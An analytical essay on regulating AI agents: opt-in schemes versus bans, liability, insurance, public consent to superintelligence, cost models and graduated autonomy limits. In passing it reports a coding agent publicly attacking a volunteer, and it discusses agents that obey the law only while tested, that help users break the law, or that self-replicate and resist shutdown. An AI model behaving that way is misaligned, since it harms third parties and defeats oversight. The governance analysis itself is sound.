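| | Rival keeps approvals | Rival drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approvals | 100 | 70 |
| Firm drops approvals | 120 | 90 |

The firm earns more by dropping approvals, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both drop approvals and earn 90 each, when they could have earned 100 each by keeping them. Nobody forced either firm, yet both would welcome a law that required approvals. An opt-in scheme can't replace that law, because neither firm can make the other keep approvals.

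If both firms would earn 110 after dropping approvals, this argument for a restriction fails, because the firms are in ordinary competition. Mill held that people who lose a contest have no right to be spared the loss unless the winner used force or fraud. Even if both firms would earn only 90, their clients might gain from lower fees. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also need to show that the damage spreads beyond the competitors until people in general lose influence over the institutions they depend on. That is a prediction about whole societies, and records of how people use coding agents can't confirm or refute it.

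*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The criticism has some force, because people who were losing jobs and influence might strike or vote for restrictions, which could slow the technology or make the change far from gradual. But they would have to act while they still had bargaining power, and a slow loss may not alarm them in time.

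A good agent might also warn its user that she was giving up too much control. This wouldn't help the two accounting firms much, since each can fully understand its position and still be unable to change it alone.

Kulveit and colleagues call for more data, comprehensive regulation and international coordination. Their argument supports coordination because a country that restrained its own firms could fall behind other countries, just as a cautious firm could fall behind its competitors. Individuals need more immediate protection. For example, a tenant whose landlord accepts rent only through an AI agent should have another way to pay at a reasonable cost.

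### Making someone pay

Society can protect third parties without forbidding a risk, by letting people take it and making them pay for any harm. If the user who opts in or the developer has to pay, they have a reason to take other people's losses seriously. It seems right for the user to pay when they were reckless in granting an agent autonomy, and for the developer to pay when the harm comes from a fault that all its agents share.

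California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. An analysis for lawmakers, California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), gives the example of a company that sells navigation software without testing it around roadworks. A self-driving car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. She can win by proving that the company failed to test properly, and the company can't reply that the AI accelerated on its own. According to the analysis, no court had yet tested the autonomy defence, so the law was mainly preventive.

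Under the law, the victim must still prove her case, and the defendant may argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or shares the blame with others. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would in effect create strict liability (liability without fault). The final text largely addresses that objection by expressly preserving those arguments.

If Shambaugh could sue the operator in California, the operator couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but could argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a volunteer. A court might then ask where the combative lines in the agent's instructions came from. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" was added to the file, which the agent was free to edit. Giving an agent that freedom and a public blog, with almost no supervision, could itself be careless.

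#### Is the agent more like an employee or a tool?

An employer generally has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts treated AI agents the same way, victims wouldn't need to prove that the user had done anything wrong. But the law of agency applies only to legal persons. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Ninth Circuit's description of Comet's assistant fits that view.

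Somebody who uses a tool carefully usually owes nothing for an accident, though the maker may have to pay if the tool was defective. If it wasn't, the victim bears the loss. Making users liable for their AI agents' faults, as employers are for their employees', would close this gap. It would also make families pay for faults they had no way to detect, so the rule seems better suited to businesses, which can include the risk in their prices.

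Contract law already makes people answer for much of what their agents do. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human has reviewed the terms. If a household's agent orders a $90 repair, the plumber can generally expect the household to pay. If he mistypes his price and the agent gives him no chance to correct it, the act may let him undo the deal. The act gives the household no matching right when its agent misreads the price, although the ordinary law of mistake might help.

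#### What insurance can add

Insurance can pay victims when the person responsible has no money. Suppose one household agent in 1,000 causes a stranger a loss of 20,000 euros each year. Covering those losses would cost each household 20 euros a year, plus the insurer's expenses. The insurer could charge less for agents that ask before publishing anything, which would give users a reason to keep prompts that mainly protect other people. Many countries require drivers to insure against injuring others, and a legislature could require similar cover from anyone who runs an agent at level 5.

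This works best when accidents are independent. A single fault could make the same agent misdirect the rent in a million homes on one morning. At 20 euros per household, the insurer would have collected 20 million euros, but if the average rent was 900 euros and nobody could recover the money, the losses would be 900 million. An insurer might respond by capping its payments or excluding shared faults, which would leave the largest accidents uncovered.

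### Where liability fails

The threat of paying damages has little effect on someone who couldn't pay them. Suppose a man with 50,000 euros runs an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing 5 million euros of damage. The expected cost to other people is 5,000 euros. His expected loss is only 50 euros, because he can't lose more than he has. If a safeguard costing 500 euros would remove the danger, he would save money by not buying it.

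Compulsory insurance narrows that gap, but only up to the policy's limit. It also pays after the event, and money can't repair some harms, such as death. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim.

Victims also need to know whom to sue. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh came forward voluntarily but stayed anonymous. They had also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh contrasts this with the news site Ars Technica, whose report on the incident included AI-fabricated quotations from him. Readers knew who was responsible, so the usual reputational pressure led the site to retract the article and its reporter to apologise.

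The delegation credentials described earlier would tie an agent to a responsible person, which would help on sites that refuse agents without them. But somebody running an open model on a home computer can leave the credential out and let the agent pose as a human, and the site would have to recognise it as an agent to refuse it.

Lawsuits would be even less useful against gradual disempowerment. One accounting firm's decision to drop approvals might do no measurable harm to the public, even if a million such decisions together did, so a court could hardly make that firm pay for the decline of human influence.

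### Can a whole society consent?

When liability can't protect third parties, one alternative is to ask all of them for consent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A US bill described earlier would also ban superintelligence.

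The statement combines a default restriction with an opt-in for society as a whole. It needs both conditions because scientists can estimate how likely people are to lose control of a system, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to accept that risk for everyone else. The public could accept the risk, but only if it had a reasonable idea of how large it was.

#### How to measure it

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to measure support, and the institute published one of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The figure is good evidence of opposition to rapid development. It can't show how many people would agree to lift a ban, because it combines those who might accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with those who never would.

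The statement doesn't define strong support either. If 68% of people favoured ending the ban, it would end under a 60% threshold and continue under a 75% one. Somebody would have to choose the threshold before the vote, since afterwards each side would favour one that let it win.

A poll can also resemble an approval prompt for the whole population, with respondents quickly saying yes to something few of them have studied. A citizens' assembly gives its randomly chosen members time to hear evidence and question experts before they vote. But an assembly is small. If 100 members split evenly, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a narrow majority would be weak evidence of what the country thinks.

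In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered the constitutional restrictions on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing them. In a 2018 referendum, about 66% of voters agreed to remove them. An assembly on AI could similarly examine the evidence and help word the question, leaving the decision to everyone. This process would be slow, but the delay matters less if a ban stays in place until the vote.

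A national vote still couldn't give consent for people abroad, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them too. Requiring every country to agree would give each one a veto. If 190 countries each had a 99% chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree is

0.99^190 ≈ 15%

Counting all the world's votes together would avoid the veto, but a few populous countries could then decide for the rest. People who haven't been born can't give their view under any method.

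#### What the outvoted are owed

If 75% of voters accept a risk, the other 25% still haven't consented to it. Mill warned in *On Liberty* against the "tyranny of the majority". People put up with losing votes on taxes or roads partly because they keep their basic rights and can try to reverse the decision later. If the danger is that nobody could ever reverse the decision, the chance to vote again gives them little protection.

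The majority required should therefore rise with the severity and permanence of the possible harm. For superintelligence, people who were outvoted could also reasonably demand stronger evidence of safety than the majority would accept, because no compensation could make up for the worst outcome. For ordinary agents, they can have more practical protection, such as a human alternative. A society that votes to let AI agents handle public services could still guarantee one to anyone who refuses to deal with agents, and have the services that save money by using them pay for it.

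People who want the technology can be outvoted too. A patient with an incurable illness might accept a large risk for a chance that superintelligence would find a treatment, and a ban would protect others by overriding her choice. She is owed a ban that is no wider than the danger requires and has a fixed review date. The statement's prohibition covers only superintelligence, so researchers could keep using less powerful AI to look for her treatment. A later vote can lift the ban, but it may come too late to help her.

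## When is an opt-in scheme better than a default restriction?

Most decisions about AI agents are smaller than whether to allow superintelligence and don't call for a national vote. Someone still has to decide, for each kind of task, whether users may accept the risk themselves or the law should limit everyone.

### The case for letting people choose

The same agent can be worth much more to one person than to another. A retired accountant who enjoys going through her bills gains almost nothing from software that pays them. A man whose arthritis makes typing painful might gladly put up with an occasional wrong payment. If the law required a person to approve every payment, he would lose most of the benefit, while she would lose nothing. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) opposes full autonomy, but it mentions an agent that could help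 a blind person navigate busy staircases, which could hardly stop for approval before every action.

Unlike a regulator, the people concerned can see these differences, and they have a claim to decide for themselves. Under Mill's harm principle, protecting a competent adult from her own choice isn't a good enough reason to overrule her. Her claim is weaker if she doesn't understand the risk, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

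Use also produces evidence. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a regulator who can find out whether AI is harmful only by letting people use it. Suppose that a new kind of agent brings benefits of 10 a year. If it is harmful, it also does damage of 30 a year, and the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance of that. The first year looks like a bad bet:

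10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2

But in Gans's model, a year of full use shows whether the agent is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it. There is a 60% chance that it proves harmless and brings another 10 in the second year. Ignoring discounting, the two years together are worth

−2 + 0.6 × 10 = 4

so the regulator should allow the agent. If nobody could withdraw it, the second year would be as bad a bet as the first. The total would be −4, and the regulator should refuse.

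In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach the more cautious conclusion that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. As Gans points out, they assume that this knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The disagreement is therefore partly about where an agent's faults show up. Testers can find some faults in a laboratory, for example by planting a false invoice. Others may appear only when the agent deals with real customers and criminals, so delaying deployment would not reveal them.

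An opt-in scheme doesn't produce this evidence automatically, however. If an agent pays the wrong company and the family fixes the mistake without reporting it, nobody else learns from it. Gans's argument supports opt-in schemes much more strongly when they require providers to report errors.

Bans can also lead people to use agents where no one can monitor them. Gusto's engineers were tempted to bypass permission checks just to avoid prompts, and anyone with a good enough computer can run an open model at home. A ban might stop cautious users while reckless ones carry on unobserved. This is a serious objection to banning cheap, private use, but a weaker one to rules for banks and hospitals, which are inspected and can lose their licences.

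### The case for a restriction

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research, and asked how an agent's growing autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that more autonomy could help or hurt some values, including efficiency, but that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people give up control.

An AI agent's level of autonomy depends on who decides what the software can do. In a simple system, developers write the program and the AI model only fills in some text. As autonomy increases, the model chooses which tools to use, and then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers can block a whole type of harm, for instance by preventing the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around those limits that they never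 thought of. This is a problem for consent as well as security, because users can't weigh risks that the developer couldn't list.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. The paper concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and recommends agents that leave people some control.

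The review shows that risks increase with autonomy, but it doesn't measure them, so it can't show that they exceed the benefits. Also, a law against "fully autonomous agents" could ban a common tool or nothing at all, depending on how it defines full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a locked test environment would stay within such constraints, even if nobody watched it. Yet their table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include coding tools that many developers use every day. Lassiter and Bent report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, and include a scale on which full autonomy means doing all tasks without oversight. The most defensible version of the law would forbid removing an agent's predefined constraints.

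Other researchers have resisted a blanket rule. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) agrees that full autonomy isn't generally a desirable goal, because the person in charge loses control, but allows for exceptions and stresses the value of saving human effort. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses what people would give up if agents could never adjust their own objectives. An agent without that ability may get stuck when two aims conflict and neither option is better overall, for example when one electricity supplier is cheaper and another is greener. The paper leaves open whether the freedom to resolve such conflicts is worth the risk. The loss seems small for a household, since the agent can ask which supplier to choose.

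In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and will break the law for them if they can get away with it. In high-stakes settings, above all in government, they would let nobody deploy an agent before showing that it refuses illegal orders. An opt-in scheme is no safeguard against henchmen, because the person who consents gains from the harm. For example, an official who wants to spy on political opponents would willingly opt in.

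O'Keefe and colleagues argue that suing after an agent breaks the law may not be enough, because a capable agent can hide what it did and governments often have legal immunity. They are uncertain, though, which advance requirements would be justified for private companies and individuals, and they warn that a badly designed approval system could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

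Published replies raise two problems. The first is whether law-following is technically feasible, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines along with whether it is legally sound. An agent might obey the law only while someone is testing it, a behaviour that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists among the known risks of losing control. The second problem is that the law may be the wrong standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging when vast numbers of fast agents do. For instance, sophisticated agents could learn to get round rules written to stop human traders from manipulating markets. Passing a test of lawfulness is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, although failing one would be a very good reason to keep it out of a police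 force.

Markets might have made such rules unnecessary if people had refused to use unsafe agents. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni once predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this hasn't happened.

### A simple cost model

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate when each policy is better. Suppose letting an agent act without asking is worth between 0 and 100 euros a year to each person, with people spread evenly across that range. Each user loses an average of 20 euros a year through the agent's mistakes, and other people together lose 10 euros per user.

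A well-informed user who thinks only of herself opts in if her benefit exceeds 20 euros. That means 80% of people opt in, with benefits that run from 20 to 100 and average 60. Averaged over everyone, including those who stay out, the yearly gain is

0.8 × (60 − 20 − 10) = 24 euros

A ban that everybody obeys yields 0, because nobody gains or loses anything. The same calculation gives the other results:

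| Users | Loss to others | Opt in if benefit exceeds | Share who opt in | Their average benefit | Total loss per user | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 10 | 20 | 80% | 60 | 30 | 24 |
| Informed | 35 | 20 | 80% | 60 | 55 | 4 |
| Think their own loss is 5 | 35 | 5 | 95% | 52.5 | 55 | −2.4 |
| Informed | 50 | 20 | 80% | 60 | 70 | −8 |
| Informed, and pay for all harm | 50 | 70 | 30% | 85 | 70 | 4.5 |

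When others lose 35 euros per user, an opt-in scheme is still slightly better than a ban if users know their own risk. If users instead expect to lose only 5 euros themselves, another 15% of people opt in. These extra users benefit by 12.50 euros on average, but their use costs them 20 euros and others 35, which makes the scheme worse than a ban. If others lost only 10 euros per user, the same mistake would do little damage, reducing the scheme's gain over a ban from 24 euros to 21.4. People's poor judgement is therefore a weak argument for a ban when they mainly hurt themselves, but a much better one when they also hurt others.

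When the loss to others is 50 euros, even informed users do more harm than good. Full liability solves this, because a user who must pay for all the harm opts in only if her benefit exceeds the total harm of 70 euros. In this model, an opt-in scheme with informed users and full liability is never worse than a ban, so anyone who wants a ban has to show that users are badly informed, that liability doesn't work, or that the model leaves out something important.

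Bad information can also defeat liability. Suppose users think the risk is a quarter of its true size. They expect to lose 5 euros themselves and to pay 12.50 in damages, so everyone with a benefit above 17.50 opts in:

0.825 × (58.75 − 70) ≈ −9.3 euros

That is worse than having informed users and no liability. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proves a similar result for AI developers. An overly optimistic developer underestimates the damages it will pay and releases products that a better-informed regulator would hold back. A cap on damages makes this problem worse.

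More elaborate models also produce mixed results. Zhang and Xu compared two extremes, full user control and full platform control over whether agents may enter users' online accounts. User control produced the better outcome in about 54% of the combinations they compared, and platform control in about 46%. They offer this as an illustration, and the percentages are not the odds that either side is right because they depend on the assumptions Zhang and Xu chose.

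The simple model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It uses average losses, so it treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 20,000 euros as equal to a certain loss of 20 euros. That may be acceptable for money, since good years can make up for a bad one, but they can't make up for a patient's death from a wrong prescription.

Average loss also doesn't distinguish scattered accidents from a shared fault. Suppose the 10-euro loss to others comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that an agent costs a stranger 10,000 euros. If a million agents fail independently, they cause about 10 million euros of damage every year. If a shared fault makes them all fail together, the average is the same, but each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10 billion euros of damage and otherwise there is none.

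The comparison also leaves out learning. Gans's calculation shows that a scheme can lose money in its first year and still be worth having if it reveals which agents are safe. Both approaches also take resources to run. If inspectors to enforce a ban cost 3 euros per person, the ban would yield −3, which is worse than the −2.4 from the scheme with mistaken users. An opt-in scheme takes up users' time instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting the level of autonomy for each class of task at the point where expected harm and the cost of human review balance.

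### Five tests

The model and its gaps suggest five questions to ask about a task before letting users decide.

1. **Who bears the harm?** Opting in works best when the answer is the user. Other people often have no say even when the effect on them is obvious. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it studied, but these rarely gave the people affected any notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done.

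2. **Can someone undo it?** If so, mistakes are cheaper, and a regulator can allow a trial and stop it later. Tomašev and colleagues accordingly want tighter limits on actions with lasting effects.

3. **Can users judge the risk?** It helps if they can check the result, as a customer can check a bill against a receipt. When users overlook harm to themselves, they will also pay more for a bad product. Guerreiro and colleagues show that developers then have even less reason to hold it back.

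4. **Could many agents fail together?** Nobody can see this from one household. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) warns that agents can cause harm together even if each follows its rules, while current regulation, including the EU's AI Act, assesses systems one at a time. For example, the heating agents in a block of flats might all switch on when electricity gets cheap and overload the supply.

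5. **Is refusal a real option?** The model assumes that people opt in only if they expect to gain. A tenant whose building uses agents she never chose may gain nothing, so her participation proves nothing about whether she benefits.

Different answers call for different remedies, so counting them won't settle a case. If users can't judge a risk, an expert can set limits and let them choose within those limits. If agents could fail together, someone has to monitor the whole system. If people can't refuse, they need another way to get the service. A flat ban makes the most sense when the harm is severe and permanent and falls on people who never agreed to it.

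### Four cases

| | Paying bills | Changing company software | Renewing prescriptions | Releasing an agent nobody can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the household | The company and its customers | Mostly the patient | Potentially everyone |
| Can someone undo it? | Often, and a cap limits the loss | Usually, before release | Not always | No |
| Can users judge it? | Yes, for familiar bills | Experts can, if they have time | Rarely | No |
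| Could many fail together? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can people refuse? | Usually | The company can; staff and customers may not | Yes, if they can reach a doctor | No |
| Best fit | Opt-in with spending limits | Company's choice, with checks before release | Waiver plus consent | Ban |

For household bills, an opt-in scheme is clearly better than a general restriction, because the family knows roughly what it should pay and a cap keeps a mistake affordable. The exception is a fault shared by many agents, such as the million misdirected rent payments, which no family could detect in advance. A narrow rule for banks and agent providers would deal with that. It might require banks to pause payments when thousands of agents suddenly switch to the same new payee. Each household could still decide whether to use an agent and how much it may spend.

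A company that lets an agent change its software can usually restore the previous version. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore treats saving changes to a code repository as reversible and sending commands to a chemical plant as irreversible. The paper also recommends that organisations never give an agent more autonomy than they are prepared to answer for. That is a good rule as long as the organisation pays for most of the damage.

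A company can undo an agent's changes to software only until customers start using it. If a faulty update exposes customers' medical records, restoring the old code won't make the records private again. The company could sensibly let an agent edit and test code freely but require approval from a person or a separate, well-tested check before anything goes live. If the software controls a chemical plant, the neighbours bear much of the risk and haven't agreed to it, so the law should set the minimum checks.

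For prescription renewals, the first test favours letting patients choose, because they take the tablets. But a patient probably can't tell whether her dose still suits her kidneys, and a mistake could injure her permanently. Her consent is necessary but can't replace a medical judgement. A waiver that starts with doctors checking every case, as Utah's does, is better here than a ban or consent alone.

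A patient who can't get an appointment has few alternatives, but under the fifth test that is no reason to take the service away, because it makes the service more valuable to her. It would be a problem if clinics stopped renewing prescriptions themselves and sent everyone to the software.

A user's consent can't justify releasing an agent that nobody can switch off. Suppose the agent copies itself to rented computers and pays for them with money it earns online. The *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* lists self-replication, gathering resources and resistance to shutdown among the main dangers of losing control. The user can no longer withdraw her consent, everyone else faces a risk they had no chance to refuse, and a claim for damages wouldn't stop the agent.

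Gans's case for learning through use fails too, since nobody could act on what they learned. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator should allow an irreversible release only if its benefits to society, judged before release, are at least as great as the expected harm to everyone. It would be hard to show this for an agent that resists shutdown, because the possible harm has no obvious upper limit. Mitchell and colleagues' position is therefore most convincing here.

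The ban would have to take effect before release, because it might be impossible to enforce afterwards. It would apply mainly to developers and companies that rent out computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical measures to keep dangerous agents off large computing systems, which could help. Researchers could still study such behaviour in a sealed environment, where they can turn off the power.

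### Choosing beneath a ceiling

Many tasks are riskier than paying household bills but less dangerous than running an agent that nobody can stop. For these, the law can let users choose how much autonomy to give an agent, up to a certified limit. An adjustable limit is more useful, because it could start low while nobody knows how often the agent fails and rise as evidence comes in.

Guerreiro and colleagues work out a two-stage version in which the regulator, if the risk is uncertain enough, first limits the agent to a small group of users. It then either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the agent. The test group should be large enough to reveal problems but small enough to limit the damage. They cite Anthropic's restricted launch of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example, though the company imposed that restriction itself.

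In their model, this policy does better than any simple tax on harm because a limit on users works whatever the developer believes about the risk. But they judge success by the regulator's beliefs, so if an overly pessimistic regulator blocks a safe agent, that still counts as the right decision. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two broadly agree about the dangers, and courts can make developers pay. Faulty invoice software may meet those conditions, but a new kind of medical agent probably won't.

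Companies can use a moving ceiling on autonomy internally, and *Soei* (2026) proposes one for coding agents. At the lowest level, the agent only suggests changes. At a higher level, it may edit files without approval for each step if it verifies or flags every claim it makes about its work. At the highest level, it can deploy software unsupervised, within rules that people set. That level requires signed records of where each piece of work came from and a log that others can replay. The agent earns each level separately for each type of task, and loses it automatically if its results get worse, for example after a change of model.

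*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) also proposes that agents gain autonomy by proving reliable, not by being assumed ready. *Soei* is more useful in practice because it specifies what evidence each step requires and what would reverse it. It also suits software unusually well, since a company can rerun earlier tests on its current agent overnight, while a regulator can't rerun a year of prescriptions.

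*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) adds a financial incentive. The company that deploys an agent puts up a bond and loses part of it if the agent causes verified harm. The company has no further liability to outsiders while the agent stays within its authorised limits, but its liability is uncapped if the agent exceeds them. This gives the company a strong reason to keep the agent within those limits. The bond must be large enough, however, because a small one would let the company cause a lot of harm at little cost while its agent stays within the limits.

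All these designs depend on having enough evidence, and a single user can't supply it. Suppose a regulator will raise the bill-paying agent's limit from 200 to 500 euros once it is 95% confident that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account. Even if the agent makes no mistakes at all, that takes about 30,000 payments, because

0.9999^30,000 ≈ 5%

A household with four bills a month would need 625 years to test an agent on 30,000 payments. A thousand such households could do it in under eight months if their providers pooled the results. The maximum payment allowed to the agent should therefore depend on the pooled results, and each family should decide how far below that maximum to set its own limit. Thirty thousand small payments would still be weak evidence of how the agent handles a 5,000-euro invoice, which might attract a more skilful fraud, so the maximum should rise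 in steps.

Greater capability alone shouldn't raise the limit on an agent's autonomy. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if a technology's possible damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. An agent that can negotiate contracts as well as pay bills could save a household more money, but it could also commit the household to much larger debts.

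The regulator must also be able to lower the limit on payments an agent can make without approval, even though this affects people who have done nothing wrong. If a serious fault appears and the regulator cuts the limit from 500 euros to 200 overnight, families who relied on the higher limit may have a 350-euro rent payment due in the morning. The agent would have to hold the payment and ask them to approve it. Providers should build and test that fallback before the limit is first raised.
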